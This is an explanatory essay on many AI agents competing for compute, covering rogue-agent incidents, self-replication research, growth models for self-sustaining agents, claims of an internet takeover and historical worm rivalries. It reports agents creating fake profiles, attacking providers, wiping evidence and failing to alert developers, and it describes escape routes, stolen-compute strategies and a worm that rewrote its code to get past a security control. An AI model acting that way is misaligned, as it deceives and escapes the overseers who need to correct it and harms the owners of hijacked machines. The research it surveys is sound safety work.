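# Many AI agents competing for resources, and whether defensive agents can keep people safe

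## What a world of many competing AI agents means

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using software tools, with little human direction. In the future, many agents may compete for computing power, money, energy and influence, with none of them dominant. Much of the writing on the dangers of advanced AI is instead about a single system that grows more powerful than every government, company and rival AI. Researchers disagree about whether people would be safe in a world of many competing agents, and particularly about whether some agents could protect people from the others.

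In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished between a unipolar world, where one system dominates, and a multipolar world, where several or many systems hold comparable power. A multipolar world could consist of five systems, each under a national government, or ten million small agents trading on the internet.

Having many AI systems does not by itself remove the danger. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives a six-premise argument for concern that does not require one system to dominate. One premise is that AI systems' attempts to gain power could together leave humanity permanently without control, whether through many separate failures or one large one. Carlsmith put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 percent in April 2021 and at more than 10 percent in May 2022, but described the estimate as subjective and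 highly unstable.

### What an agent consists of

Most of these agents are built around a language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce more of it. The model can only write, so a second program, the harness, turns the writing into action by running a loop that Newport, in *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, calls ask, act, report. The harness asks the model for the next step, carries it out (by running a command or sending a message, for example), reports the result to the model and asks again. The loop can run for days, and it allows an agent to act without a person checking each action. *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, which Bengio wrote when capable chatbots were still new, tied the danger of losing control to systems that act in the world without such checks.

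An AI agent uses compute, meaning chips and running time, at every step, and somebody has to supply it. Without compute, the agent stops running and is just a file on a disk, so compute comes first among the things agents might compete for, followed closely by money and energy.

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what the people responsible for it intend. An agent that faithfully carries out a fraudster's plan is well aligned with the fraudster but dangerous to everyone else, so a world of perfectly aligned agents could still contain a lot of conflict.

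### Who the competitors are

The most ordinary competitor is an agent that serves a company, a state or a person. Two firms' purchasing agents might bid for the same data-centre capacity, or two governments' agents might probe each other's networks. These agents compete because their owners do, and each owner pays for its agent's compute and can stop paying.

A rogue agent acts against or outside the wishes of the people responsible for it, sometimes while still running on machines that its developer or tester controls. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found such behaviour in its own tests in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos model created fake profiles, attacked service providers and then wiped the evidence, and that some of the activity was aimed at real people. A commentator in the same article dislikes the phrase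 "going rogue" and argues that, in a separate case at Anthropic, the agents had only done what people told them to do. This is a fair warning against reading malice into software, but the definition used here depends on what the responsible people wanted, so it includes an agent that follows a careless instruction to a result nobody intended.

Such an agent is vulnerable because its developer can switch it off. But the developer first has to notice what it is doing, and other agents may not raise the alarm. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, none of the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents involved alerted OpenAI, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

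A self-sustaining agent obtains its own compute and money and can keep running without an owner's support. Cutting off one account or data centre might not stop it. The closest existing equivalents are much simpler kinds of malicious software. A worm copies itself from one computer to another, and a botnet is a network of hijacked computers under common control. Both use other people's machines without permission, but neither plans the way an AI agent can.

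News reports tend to call all these cases "escape", but Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, separates four kinds of event. Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to someone's system, by technical means or trickery, as human criminals do every day. Breaking out means getting past the limits of the environment meant to contain the agent. Both had happened by the time Sourbut wrote, on 9 October 2026. The other two, full escape and insider infiltration, had not, though Sourbut thought them "perhaps nearby". As the names suggest, full escape would put an agent beyond its developer's reach, and insider infiltration would involve an agent using a trusted position inside an organisation against it.

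| Event | Status in October 2026, according to Sourbut | What it would mean for the competition |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking in | Has happened | An agent can reach resources that belong to others |
| Breaking out | Has happened | Containment has failed, but the developer may still control the agent's compute |
| Full escape | Hypothetical | The developer can no longer simply switch the agent off |
| Insider infiltration | Hypothetical | An agent can misuse access that people gave it |

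An agent can fully escape its developer's control and still not be self-sufficient. For example, an agent that had copied itself to a rented server would stop running when the rent ran out.

The headlines of 2026 fit Sourbut's picture. On 30 November, Miner (2026), in *"The AI Escaped" Is Four Different Stories*, sorted the year's reports into four categories: an agent that exploited flaws in its containment (the Hugging Face case), a wrongly configured test involving Anthropic and the security firm Irregular, a problem of misplaced trust between the coding tool Cursor and the computer hosting it, and a controlled study by Anthropic that used a decoy. Miner says the weak point in the first three was ordinary computing infrastructure. None of the four categories is an agent that pays for its own operation, so self-sustaining agents remain a forecast even though rogue agents were reported in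 2026.

### Why agents with different goals want the same things

AI agents with unrelated goals, such as proving theorems and selling shoes, could still compete for the same resources. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the standard explanation in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), which opens with the example of a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. The robot would play better with more computing power, which it could buy if it had money, and it could win no more games once somebody unplugged it. A good enough planner would therefore pursue wealth and survival as means to winning, even though nobody gave it a desire for either. The same reasoning applies to agents that prove theorems or sell shoes. Bostrom later used the term instrumental convergence for this tendency of agents with different final goals to pursue the same means.

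Carlsmith specifies more carefully which agents the argument covers. They must make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, based on a model of the world. They must also have what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness, meaning that their model represents the effects of gaining and keeping power with reasonable accuracy. Agents that meet both conditions have, by default, a reason to gain "various types of power". The claim does not cover a system that lacks either one, however capable it is.

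Newport cites AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as AI that works well with no fear of rogue activity. He says the same of Tesla's self-driving software and Cicero, which plays the board game Diplomacy. Cicero plans and negotiates to take territory, but only within the game. These examples are good evidence that skill alone does not make a system seek resources. They are weaker evidence about the agents that would compete for resources, which run for days with open-ended instructions and internet access.

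Nor does the argument show that an agent of the right type would want unlimited power. Some notation helps. Let p(r) be the chance that an agent reaches its goal with resources r, let v be the worth of success on the agent's own scale, and let c(r) be the cost of getting those resources, including the risk that someone catches the agent and shuts it down. Gathering more pays only while

v × p′(r) > c′(r),

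where p′(r) and c′(r) are the extra chance and the extra cost that come with one more unit. Omohundro's reasoning supports the claim that p′(r) is above zero for a very wide range of goals. It says nothing about how large p′(r) is. For an agent with the task of booking a flight, the chance of success is close to certain once it has a few minutes of compute and the price of a ticket, and a second data centre adds almost nothing. For an agent with the task of making as much money as possible, there is no such point.

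Bostrom replied that even an agent with a modest goal can never be perfectly sure that it has succeeded, so it might keep using resources to check, for ever smaller gains in certainty. According to the inequality, this reply works for an agent that puts a huge value on a tiny increase in the probability of success and finds more resources very easy to get. It fails if resources are hard to get or if the designers have built in a point at which the agent treats its result as good enough.

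Rivals change both how hard it is for an agent to gather more resources and how much it gains by doing so. Other agents that guard their own resources or punish theft make gathering harder and riskier. But when success depends on outbidding or outlasting others, how much an agent needs depends on what they hold, so an agent that would have stopped early on its own has reason to continue. Much of the disagreement is about which effect is stronger.

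### Defensive agents

Carlsmith points out that an AI agent seeking power would work against the people trying to stop it, and would adjust when they changed their methods. Nuclear contamination, by contrast, is hard to clean up but does not actively spread or evade cleanup. An agent's ability to adjust is the main reason for proposing defenders that can also adjust.

A defensive agent is an AI agent that protects systems or people, and it can do so in three ways. Some defensive agents find weaknesses in software and fix them before an attack. Others watch a running system for intruders and remove them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that Hugging Face relied substantially on AI-based defences of this second kind to detect the agent inside its systems in July 2026. A third kind would strike back by disabling the attacker's machines,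 deleting its copies or cutting off its money.

The differences between defensive agents matter more than their shared label suggests. A repairing agent works on systems whose owners have agreed to it. An agent that strikes back acts on someone else's computers, which the attacker may have hijacked from a hospital or a household. It also needs the same skills as the attacker, and an outsider who sees it at work may have trouble telling the two apart.

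Two terms from the study of war describe the problems defenders face. The offence-defence balance is how much a defender must spend to cancel a given amount of spending by an attacker. If cancelling an attacker's $1,000 takes $5,000, defenders need five times the attackers' budget to keep up. A security dilemma arises when one side's defensive steps look threatening to others, who respond in kind. For example, building an agent that can shut down other people's computers might alarm every computer owner, whereas repairing one's own software should alarm hardly anyone.

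### How capable agents are at the end of 2026

The best-known measure is the time horizon, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR gives models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and measures each task's length by how long skilled people take to finish it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, puts the horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour. The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, a pace that would multiply it by ten in a year.

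A 50 percent success rate is a low bar for an agent that has to keep itself alive. If failures occur at a constant rate, an agent with a 50 percent chance of finishing a 27-hour task would finish a 160-hour task, roughly a month of human work, less than 2 percent of the time. This estimate is too low in one respect, since agents can often notice a mistake and recover, but it shows why an agent that can finish a day's work may still be unable to run indefinitely.

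AI models are weaker at judgment than at coding. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is a mixed result for a contest between agents, because it is easy to check whether a break-in worked but much harder to tell whether a rival's offer of a truce is sincere.

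Who can get access to a capability also matters. The developer of a closed model runs it on its own or rented machines and can cut off a customer. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so neither its developer nor a government can later withdraw it. The lag between an ability appearing in closed models and in open-weight ones is therefore the time society has to prepare before that ability is permanently available.

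Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in spring 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January, a gap in capability similar to the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Another analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 benchmarks and estimated a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, even without meaning to, so the shorter estimates may understate the lag.

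If the lag carries over to the kind of work METR measures, then at METR's doubling time, a four-month lag means that the closed model can handle tasks a little over twice as long as the downloadable model can, and a ten-month lag means tasks about seven times as long. Defenders with the best closed models would have that advantage over attackers limited to models they can download.

### Three views of the contest

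People who accept most of these facts still expect very different outcomes. Some expect rival agents to hold each other in check, and defensive agents working for people to deal with most of the remaining attacks. Others expect competition to push people aside even if no agent ever attacks them, because companies and states that keep people in charge would lose ground to those that hand decisions to machines. A third group expects well-behaved defenders to lose, because they would have to obey laws, respect property and get human permission, while their opponents would not.

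## How an AI agent could pay for or seize its own computing power

The danger from rogue agents depends partly on how many can keep running. A self-sustaining agent could multiply if each copy started, on average, more than one new copy before somebody removed it.

To run on computing power it has bought or seized, an agent needs a model it can run, hardware, an income (or a way to do without one) and the ability to start copies of itself. Enough copies must also survive when people find and delete the rest.

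### What a self-sustaining agent needs

The biggest closed models would be hard for an agent to steal and move. According to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026), some may have more than 5 trillion parameters, and models of that size have to run in data centres. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a 5-trillion-parameter model would take up 5 terabytes. An agent could instead download an open-weight model, without having to steal it. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) reported in June that one such model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as leading US models in two outside evaluations of security skills.

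An agent could also copy itself without moving the model it runs on. *Personality self-replicators* describes agents built on OpenClaw, an open-source harness. A few small text files define each agent, which runs on a language model hosted elsewhere. Copying those files is far easier than moving a large model, but every copy depends on a provider that can close its account. The essay compares the likely harm to that of computer viruses and describes an existential threat as unlikely.

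An AI agent could rent computing power or steal it. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, described both routes in ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026). He said an agent could arrange to run on a cloud company's chips, where its developer could no longer switch it off. The agent would either pay the bill itself or run without the knowledge of whoever was paying. It could then hack more machines or find money, for instance in Bitcoin.

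An agent needs money and an identity that passes the cloud company's checks to rent computing power. It can avoid both requirements by hijacking someone else's machine, but the owner may notice and remove the agent.

To start a copy, the agent has to get the model onto a machine it has never used, install software that suits that machine's chips and operating system, and fix whatever goes wrong. This setup often fails for people who run AI models at home.

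### METR's 2024 analysis and the tests that followed

In November 2024, METR published an early detailed case that AI agents could replicate on a large scale, though no public model could do so at the time. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, Clymer, Wijk and Barnes found no decisive barrier to rogue agents buying compute and multiplying. They thought the population could reach the equivalent of thousands or even millions of human workers.

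The main example of income in the analysis was business email fraud, in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier to redirect a payment. Rogue agents with 5 percent of that market would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Every $100 million would rent about 5,700 chips around the clock for a year, at $2 per chip per hour. The analysis also suggested that agents could spread across many small, hidden clusters of chips, which would make them hard for the authorities to shut down.

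This was an argument about what capable agents could do, and the 5 percent was an assumption. Nobody had tested whether agents could take that share from the criminals who already held it.

Testing began with the separate steps an AI agent would need to replicate itself. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute built RepliBench (2025), a set of 86 tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, copying a model's weights from where they are stored, getting a copy running on new hardware, and staying there for a long time. The five leading models they tested succeeded at many of the parts and were improving fast, but posed no credible threat of replicating on their own.

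By May 2026, researchers could test the whole process by which a model copies itself. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, found that models could copy themselves onto other machines without human help (Landymore, *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*). According to Live in the Future, the success rate of leading models in Palisade's test rose from 6 percent to 81 percent within a year, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. The test did not measure whether an agent could earn enough to keep running or outlast people trying to delete it.

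### The computer worm experiment

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) reports an experiment in which an AI agent spread through a network and ran its own model on some of the machines it took over. An ordinary worm exploits a fixed list of weaknesses, and repairing them stops it. The researchers wanted to know whether a worm could work out a new attack for each machine.

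The researchers built an isolated network of 33 machines that resembled a company's, with Linux servers, Windows computers and smaller internet-connected devices. Each machine had at least one security weakness common in real companies. In each of 15 runs, they started one copy of the worm with no information about the network and let it run for seven days without intervening.

The worm used an open-weight model small enough to run on a single graphics chip. When it took over a machine with such a chip, it ran the model there, and copies of the worm on weaker machines sent their requests to that model. The worm needed no account with an AI company, so no AI company could have cut it off.

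In an average run, the worm identified 31.3 weaknesses, gained high-level control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, about 62 percent of the network. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations. The worm also used published security notices to exploit three weaknesses that became public only in 2026, after the model's training had ended. It sometimes rewrote its own code to get past a local security control, although nobody had instructed it to improve itself.

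Guan and colleagues conclude that self-sustaining AI threats "are no longer theoretical". Their experiment supports this for computing power inside the test network. But in each run, machines outside the network supplied the worm's first reasoning. These represented machines the worm had already infected, so the experiment did not show that a worm could start without such help.

The test conditions also favored the worm. Every machine could be broken into, whereas in a real company the weak machines sit among well-protected ones. The network had no software for detecting or fighting intruders, and nobody tried to remove the worm. On the other hand, the researchers deliberately left out features that would have helped it hide, and a criminal would have no reason to leave them out. The experiment is strong evidence that a small model can spread through a badly maintained, undefended network,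 but weak evidence about defended networks.

### Anthropic's warning about household devices

Machines with good graphics chips are expensive, and their owners tend to look after them. In October 2026, two Anthropic researchers warned in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) that small models may be months away from being able to replicate without such machines, across devices such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes. Such a population would take days to double, but nobody could shut it down from one central point.

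The researchers also tested whether a useful model would run on such hardware. They bought 15 Android television boxes for about $55 each and split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across them, because no single box had enough memory for the whole model. Together, the boxes ran it at 0.39 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of a word), so a job that required writing 100,000 tokens would take about three days.

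In a separate test of installation, a model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. Nolan reports that when small models left notes for later copies, the success rate at the setup task rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent in later ones.

The test of the full chain used eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials, and seven in the other, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事*, a Chinese news report. The smaller models could do individual steps but could not complete the whole chain. As of October, the models that could complete it were too big to run on the devices.

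Zhou and Freeman expect this gap to close by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their past rate. That rate is 13.7 points a year on the ECI, an index that combines many AI benchmarks, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“寄生繁殖”了，Anthropic用15台破电视盒子养活大模型* (2026). Extrapolating a few months ahead is fairly reliable for the index itself but less so for replication, because the small models struggled with long chains of steps, and two models with the same score may differ in how well they handle those.

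Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Linux distribution Rocky Linux, objected that "the experiment was engineered to succeed". The researchers' own software launched the agents, their instructions were to spread, and the target machines required no password. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) records another complaint, that the controlling model ran elsewhere. GLM-5.2 did the work, but it installed a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, on the devices. Copies of the smaller model could not have carried on alone.

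Critics are right that nobody has shown a self-replicating agent on household devices, as the researchers had already acknowledged. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) quotes them as saying "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator", and notes that they treat their results as an upper bound because of the missing passwords. Saxton also tested a model with 1 billion parameters on a cheap home computer and gave it a list of three devices it could control. The model tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist.

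Household devices would also supply very little computing power. A botnet called Kimwolf took over more than 2 million of them, mostly television boxes and routers. If every 15 devices ran one copy of a model, there would be about 133,000 copies, but the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn reports that their combined output would equal that of only about 40 H100s, the data-centre chips that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Renting that many H100s would cost $100 an hour, assuming $2.50 per chip. Household devices would appeal to a rogue agent because they are hard to clear of malicious software.

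### When a population of agents grows

A simple model shows what decides whether a population of agents spreads or dies out. Suppose a running copy earns r dollars an hour and costs c dollars an hour to run. Starting a new copy costs K dollars, and people remove a fraction d of all copies each hour. Each copy has r − c dollars left over every hour, which pays for (r − c)/K new copies. The population grows only if

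(r − c)/K > d.

If the left side is larger, the number of copies grows exponentially at a rate g = (r − c)/K − d per hour and doubles every 0.69/g hours. When people remove a fraction d of the copies each hour, a copy lasts 1/d hours on average. The population therefore grows if the average copy earns more in that time than it costs to start a replacement.

In an invented example, each copy of an agent earns r = $3 an hour and costs c = $2 an hour to run, and a new copy costs K = $100. The $1 left over each hour pays for one hundredth of a new copy, so the population doubles about every 69 hours if no copies are removed. If people remove more than 1 percent of copies an hour, the population shrinks.

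| Earnings per hour (r) | Running cost per hour (c) | Cost of a new copy (K) | Removed per hour (d) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | $2 | $100 | none | Doubles in 69 hours |
| $3 | $2 | $100 | 0.5% | Doubles in 139 hours |
| $3 | $2 | $100 | 1% | Stays level |
| $3 | $2 | $100 | 2% | Halves in 69 hours |
| $2.50 | $2 | $100 | 0.5% | Stays level |
| $3 | $0 (stolen compute) | $100 | 2% | Doubles in 69 hours |

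These figures assume that the copies pool their money. If each copy had to save the $100 alone, it would need 100 hours, so the population would double every 100 hours at best. Growth would also be easier to stop, because more than half the copies would have to survive those 100 hours for the population to grow. Removing about 0.7 percent of the copies an hour would be enough.

The rate at which copies can pay for new ones depends heavily on profit margins. In the example, a 17 percent fall in earnings, from $3 to $2.50, halves that rate.

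The agents' own growth would eventually cause such a fall in earnings, because customers will pay for only so much work and a given scam will fool only so many people. Suppose the opportunities open to these agents are worth $30,000 an hour in total. Up to 10,000 copies can earn $3 each, but beyond that they share a fixed sum, and each new copy lowers the earnings of the rest. With removals at 0.5 percent an hour, growth stops when earnings reach $2.50, at 12,000 copies. Without removals, it would stop at 15,000. Crowding could also raise c, since thousands of agents looking for chips would push up the rent.

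So exponential growth would be temporary, and the size of the market would determine the final number of agents. Once growth stopped, the agents would compete directly with one another, and an agent could gain by running more cheaply than the others or by getting rid of them.

Money hardly matters to a worm that steals all its compute. Its growth depends mainly on how long a copy takes to capture another machine. In the worm experiment, one copy became about 21 in 168 hours, which is growth of 1.8 percent an hour, or a doubling time of about 38 hours. At that rate, the number of copies would have stayed level if owners had found and cleaned infected machines within about 55 hours, on average. Growth was probably faster early on, when most of the machines were still uninfected, and would be slower on a network where most machines were secure.

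An agent would spread more slowly across the television boxes, but their owners are also less likely to remove it. If the number of infected boxes would otherwise double every three days, it shrinks only if people clean each one within about four days on average, and hardly anyone inspects a television box that often.

### Whether an agent could earn its keep

Several projects have tried to make agents cover their own costs. Spore.fun, which started in late 2024, gave each agent its own cryptocurrency token. The agent was supposed to pay for its servers with the proceeds, and it could create offspring with changed traits if its token did well enough. The agents ran in secure hardware enclaves, which stop even the machine's operator from tampering with the program inside. Hu and Rong studied the project in *Spore in the Wild* (2025) as an experiment in open-ended evolution.

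However, the income came from people who bought the tokens, and many people will buy a token because an AI issued it. That interest may not extend to the thousandth agent, so r in the growth condition could be high for the first few copies and close to zero for later ones.

Conway's Automaton, open-source software that Sigil Wen released in early 2026, follows the growth condition more literally. Each agent has a digital wallet and pays for its own servers and model use. It switches to a cheaper model when money runs short and stops when it runs out. A successful agent can rent another server, fund a new wallet and start a child agent there. The software doesn't provide customers, so it remains unclear whether r can stay above c. Agents that buy computing through Conway's own service also depend on a company that can refuse to serve them.

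Agents have also had difficulty with ordinary business. In Anthropic's Project Vend (2025), a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month and lost money, partly because it gave too many discounts. Newer models did better in a later phase, but people still stocked the shelves, and the shop's earnings did not have to pay for the model's compute.

If a competent lone agent can do a job at a profit, so can a company that runs the same model. The company also buys chips in bulk, gets cheaper electricity and already has customers. Suppose an hour of work costs the agent $2 and the company $1.50. The company can charge $1.90 and make money on every sale, while the agent loses money at that price and cannot save for a copy of itself. Better models would not solve this problem, because they would help both sides equally.

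For honest work this objection seems right to me-too competitors of every kind, whether a person or a machine runs them.

An agent with nothing special to offer would have to accept prices set by its larger rivals. It could survive in small markets that companies ignore, but those would fill up quickly.

Law-abiding companies stay out of crime, so they do not push down its returns. An agent that steals its compute also has running costs close to zero, lower than any company's. As the table shows, it can then survive a rate of removal that would wipe out an agent that rents its compute.

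A criminal agent would still have competitors. Gangs and intelligence services can download the same models, run them on rented or stolen machines, and use people for tasks the models do badly, such as moving money through banks. They would drive down the returns from fraud, just as companies drive down the returns from honest work. A government could also fund agents that lose money for the disruption they cause, but those agents would again depend on an owner.

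The objection therefore makes a large population of honest, self-supporting agents unlikely. It is much weaker for agents that steal, which are limited mainly by how fast owners and defenders remove them.

### Could agents take over the internet?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that within 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027), a swarm of agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". The damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, compared with a little over $10 billion from the NotPetya worm of 2017.

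Amodei presented this as a worry about what a swarm could do and gave no probability for it. The argument starts with the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents worked together against targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei argued that a more capable swarm with similar misalignment could do catastrophic damage, and that AI capabilities have been growing much faster since about the summer of 2026, as AI does more of the work of building the next AI. The essay does not explain how the agents would get from breaking into one company to controlling the internet.

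In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), Greg Notch of the security company Expel calls the idea "far-fetched". Sabin adds that the OpenAI agents were taking part in a hacking test with their safety filters turned off. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne, who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, blamed poor containment and told the Associated Press that the case was negligence. Better containment would make a repeat less likely, but it does little to answer Amodei's question about what a more capable swarm could do once it was loose.

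Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, pointed out that an ordinary botnet costs little to keep going, while a swarm of AI agents needs models and compute. The provider of a commercial model can cut the agents off, and somebody has to pay for the chips to run an open-weight model. Lee called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet".

The worm experiment weakens Lee's argument, since the worm ran its model on stolen chips, but the need for computing power still constrains agents to some extent. Most devices on the internet have no chip that can run a capable model, and 2 million household devices would provide only about as much computing power as 40 data-centre chips. A swarm that needed a lot of computing power would have to take it from data centres, where operators closely watch power use and customers' bills.

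Other specialists doubted that anything could take over the whole internet, because it combines so many networks and technologies. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify considered a total takeover nearly impossible, and thought it more useful to ask what "take over" would mean in practice. This variety has protected the internet against worms that rely on one flaw, but it offers less protection against an agent that adapts to each machine. Both the worm experiment and Anthropic's installation tests involved very different hardware and software.

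An attacker may not need to deal with that variety. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that agents could have a global effect by compromising a few widely used software suppliers. In 2024 a single faulty update from a security company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world, according to ABC News. The company sent that update through a channel its customers already trusted. To use such a channel, an attacker would first have to break into the supplier and then avoid notice long enough to send something through it.

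A brief, very expensive disruption through a shared supplier is therefore more plausible than lasting control of the whole internet. To keep control, agents would have to spread faster than people removed them on nearly every kind of network, including networks whose owners had strong reason to disconnect them and restore them from clean backups. Agents would be much more likely to survive on neglected devices, where hardly anyone looks for them.

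## What rivalry among malicious programs shows, and where the comparison fails

Malicious programs have been removing each other from victims' computers for more than twenty years. Most of the programmers wanted the machines for themselves, though a few said they were protecting the owners. None of the programs was an AI agent, but their fights are the closest record of what happens to a computer's owner when several intruders compete for the machine.

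### Welchia against Blaster, 2003

In July 2003, Microsoft released a patch for a serious flaw in Windows. Many computer owners had not installed it by 11 August, when the Blaster worm began to spread through the flaw. Blaster infected more than 100,000 computers in its first week. A second worm, called Welchia or Nachi, followed on 18 August. It entered through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, downloaded and installed Microsoft's patch, and restarted the computer. According to UC Davis' *Campus Identifies "Nachi" (aka "Welchia") Internet Worm*, it would also delete itself on 1 January 2004.

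Welchia's author seems to have wanted to repair machines, but the worm did serious harm. Each infected machine looked for targets by sending a short test message to one internet address after another, and when many did this at once, they filled whole networks with traffic. Rowe's *Urgent* (2003), a message to security staff at other universities, reported that the worm "effectively stopped all traffic" at Oakland University in Michigan, where a power cut had added to the trouble. In Vancouver, Air Canada passengers queued while staff checked them in by hand. CBS News' *New Worms On Cyber-Prowl* adds that Welchia interfered with the Kentucky state computers that handled Medicaid, food stamps and child support.

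The US Navy and Marine Corps were building a single internal network for nearly 400,000 users, and Blaster had not affected any computer on it. Then Welchia, a worm that removed Blaster from the computers it infected, got in, and many users lost e-mail and internet access. On 21 August the worm was still affecting about 5,000 computers, according to Nextgov's *Virus worms into NMCI* (2003), and technicians had to travel to some small sites to make repairs.

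Precautions against Welchia caused trouble too. When the US State Department cut off part of its network to contain the worm, background checks on visa applicants stopped for nine hours. Welchia had not infected the checking system itself, according to IT World Canada's *State Department visa system disrupted by virus*.

Owners could not rely on Welchia's repairs either. Microsoft's *Virus alert about the Nachi worm* warned that Welchia installed the patch improperly, which could leave a computer vulnerable and cause problems when the owner tried to install the real one. Companies that had patched in time could still suffer from Welchia's traffic, according to InternetNews' *‘Friendly’ Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc*. When a second version appeared, this time to remove a worm called Mydoom, eWeek's *Next-Generation Nachi Worm Offers Political Message* recalled that the first had become a bigger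 problem than Blaster for many corporations. The computer scientist Nicholas Weaver had already written in *msblast.d and a review of defensive worms* (2003) that the Navy's trouble should be "the final nail in the coffin" for the idea of defensive worms.

Bad programming caused some of this, and a worm that searched more slowly would have done less damage. But the author could not test Welchia on thousands of unfamiliar networks, and the people running those networks had no way to tell it to stop. Welchia also failed to eliminate Blaster, which was still probing the internet from more than 200,000 addresses a year later.

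### Netsky against Bagle and Mydoom, 2004

In early 2004, three worms that spread by e-mail competed for Windows PCs. Bagle and Mydoom left hidden entrances, or backdoors, through which spammers could send junk mail from the infected computers. An analyst quoted in the NZ Herald thought that spammers had written both, and that the author of the third worm, Netsky, had no profit motive. New versions of Netsky deleted the other two worms. Bagle's author replied inside the code of the next Bagle: "don't ruin our business, wanna start a war?" (Silicon Republic's *It’s war as worm writers trade secret insults in code* (2004) printed the message.)

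The rival programmers fought by releasing new versions of their worms. The Register's *War of the worms turns into war of words* (2004) counted nine versions of Bagle and three of Netsky in less than a week, plus a new version of Mydoom that Netsky could not disable. The article also raised the possibility that the feud was a smokescreen by people working together. That became less likely in May, when German police arrested a student, Sven Jaschan, who admitted writing more than two dozen versions of Netsky. The journalist Bernhard Warner reported that rival programmers apparently celebrated by sending out a virus containing Jaschan's photograph.

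Netsky protected the owners of infected PCs poorly. It removed the spammers' worm but then used the computer to mail out copies of itself. Some mail servers clogged up, and users struggled to keep their protection current against two or three new variants a day, according to Network Computing. DW's *Germany's World Class Computer Worms* (2004) held Jaschan responsible for 70 percent of the worms in circulation in the first half of the year, a figure that includes Sasser, another worm he wrote.

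### Mirai against Hajime and BrickerBot, 2016–17

Mirai took over cameras, video recorders and home routers by trying 62 factory-set logins, and its operators used the devices to flood websites with traffic. It infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and 600,000 at its peak, according to Antonakakis, April and colleagues, in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*. Once on a device, it shut down the remote-login services that a rival might use to enter and killed competing malware, including other versions of Mirai. Many versions soon appeared because the code became public on 30 September 2016. Antonakakis and colleagues found 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure.

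Many owners probably noticed nothing, since their cameras still worked and the flood of traffic hit somebody else. Other owners were affected in November, when a new variant attacked home routers and caused an outage at Deutsche Telekom, the German network operator.

A rival worm called Hajime used the same logins as Mirai, plus two more. It had no code for attacking websites. It blocked four of the network ports that such malware exploits, and about every ten minutes it displayed a message from its author, who claimed to be "just a white hat, securing some systems". Symantec, a security company, agreed that Hajime made devices more secure but pointed out that it also installed a backdoor, so the author could have turned the devices into a huge botnet at any time. Hajime also changed only a device's temporary memory, so restarting the device removed the protection and left it open to whichever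 worm found it first.

BrickerBot's author, who used the name Janit0r, went further and destroyed devices. In an interview quoted by Silicon UK, Janit0r said that the program first tried to secure a device, and that destroying it was "plan B" for devices that were unlikely to be securable. To destroy a device, BrickerBot overwrote its storage with random data. Bangladesh CIRT's *BrickerBot Author Retires Claiming to Have Bricked over 10 Million IoTs* reports Janit0r's claim to have destroyed more than 10 million devices. Those devices could never join a botnet again, and their owners had to replace them or have them repaired.

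### The cryptocurrency miners, about 2019–21

Cryptocurrency mining turns processor time into money, so criminal groups that broke into cloud servers to mine were competing for compute. Two mining programs on the same processor have to share it, so a group that deletes its rival's program can roughly double its income from that server.

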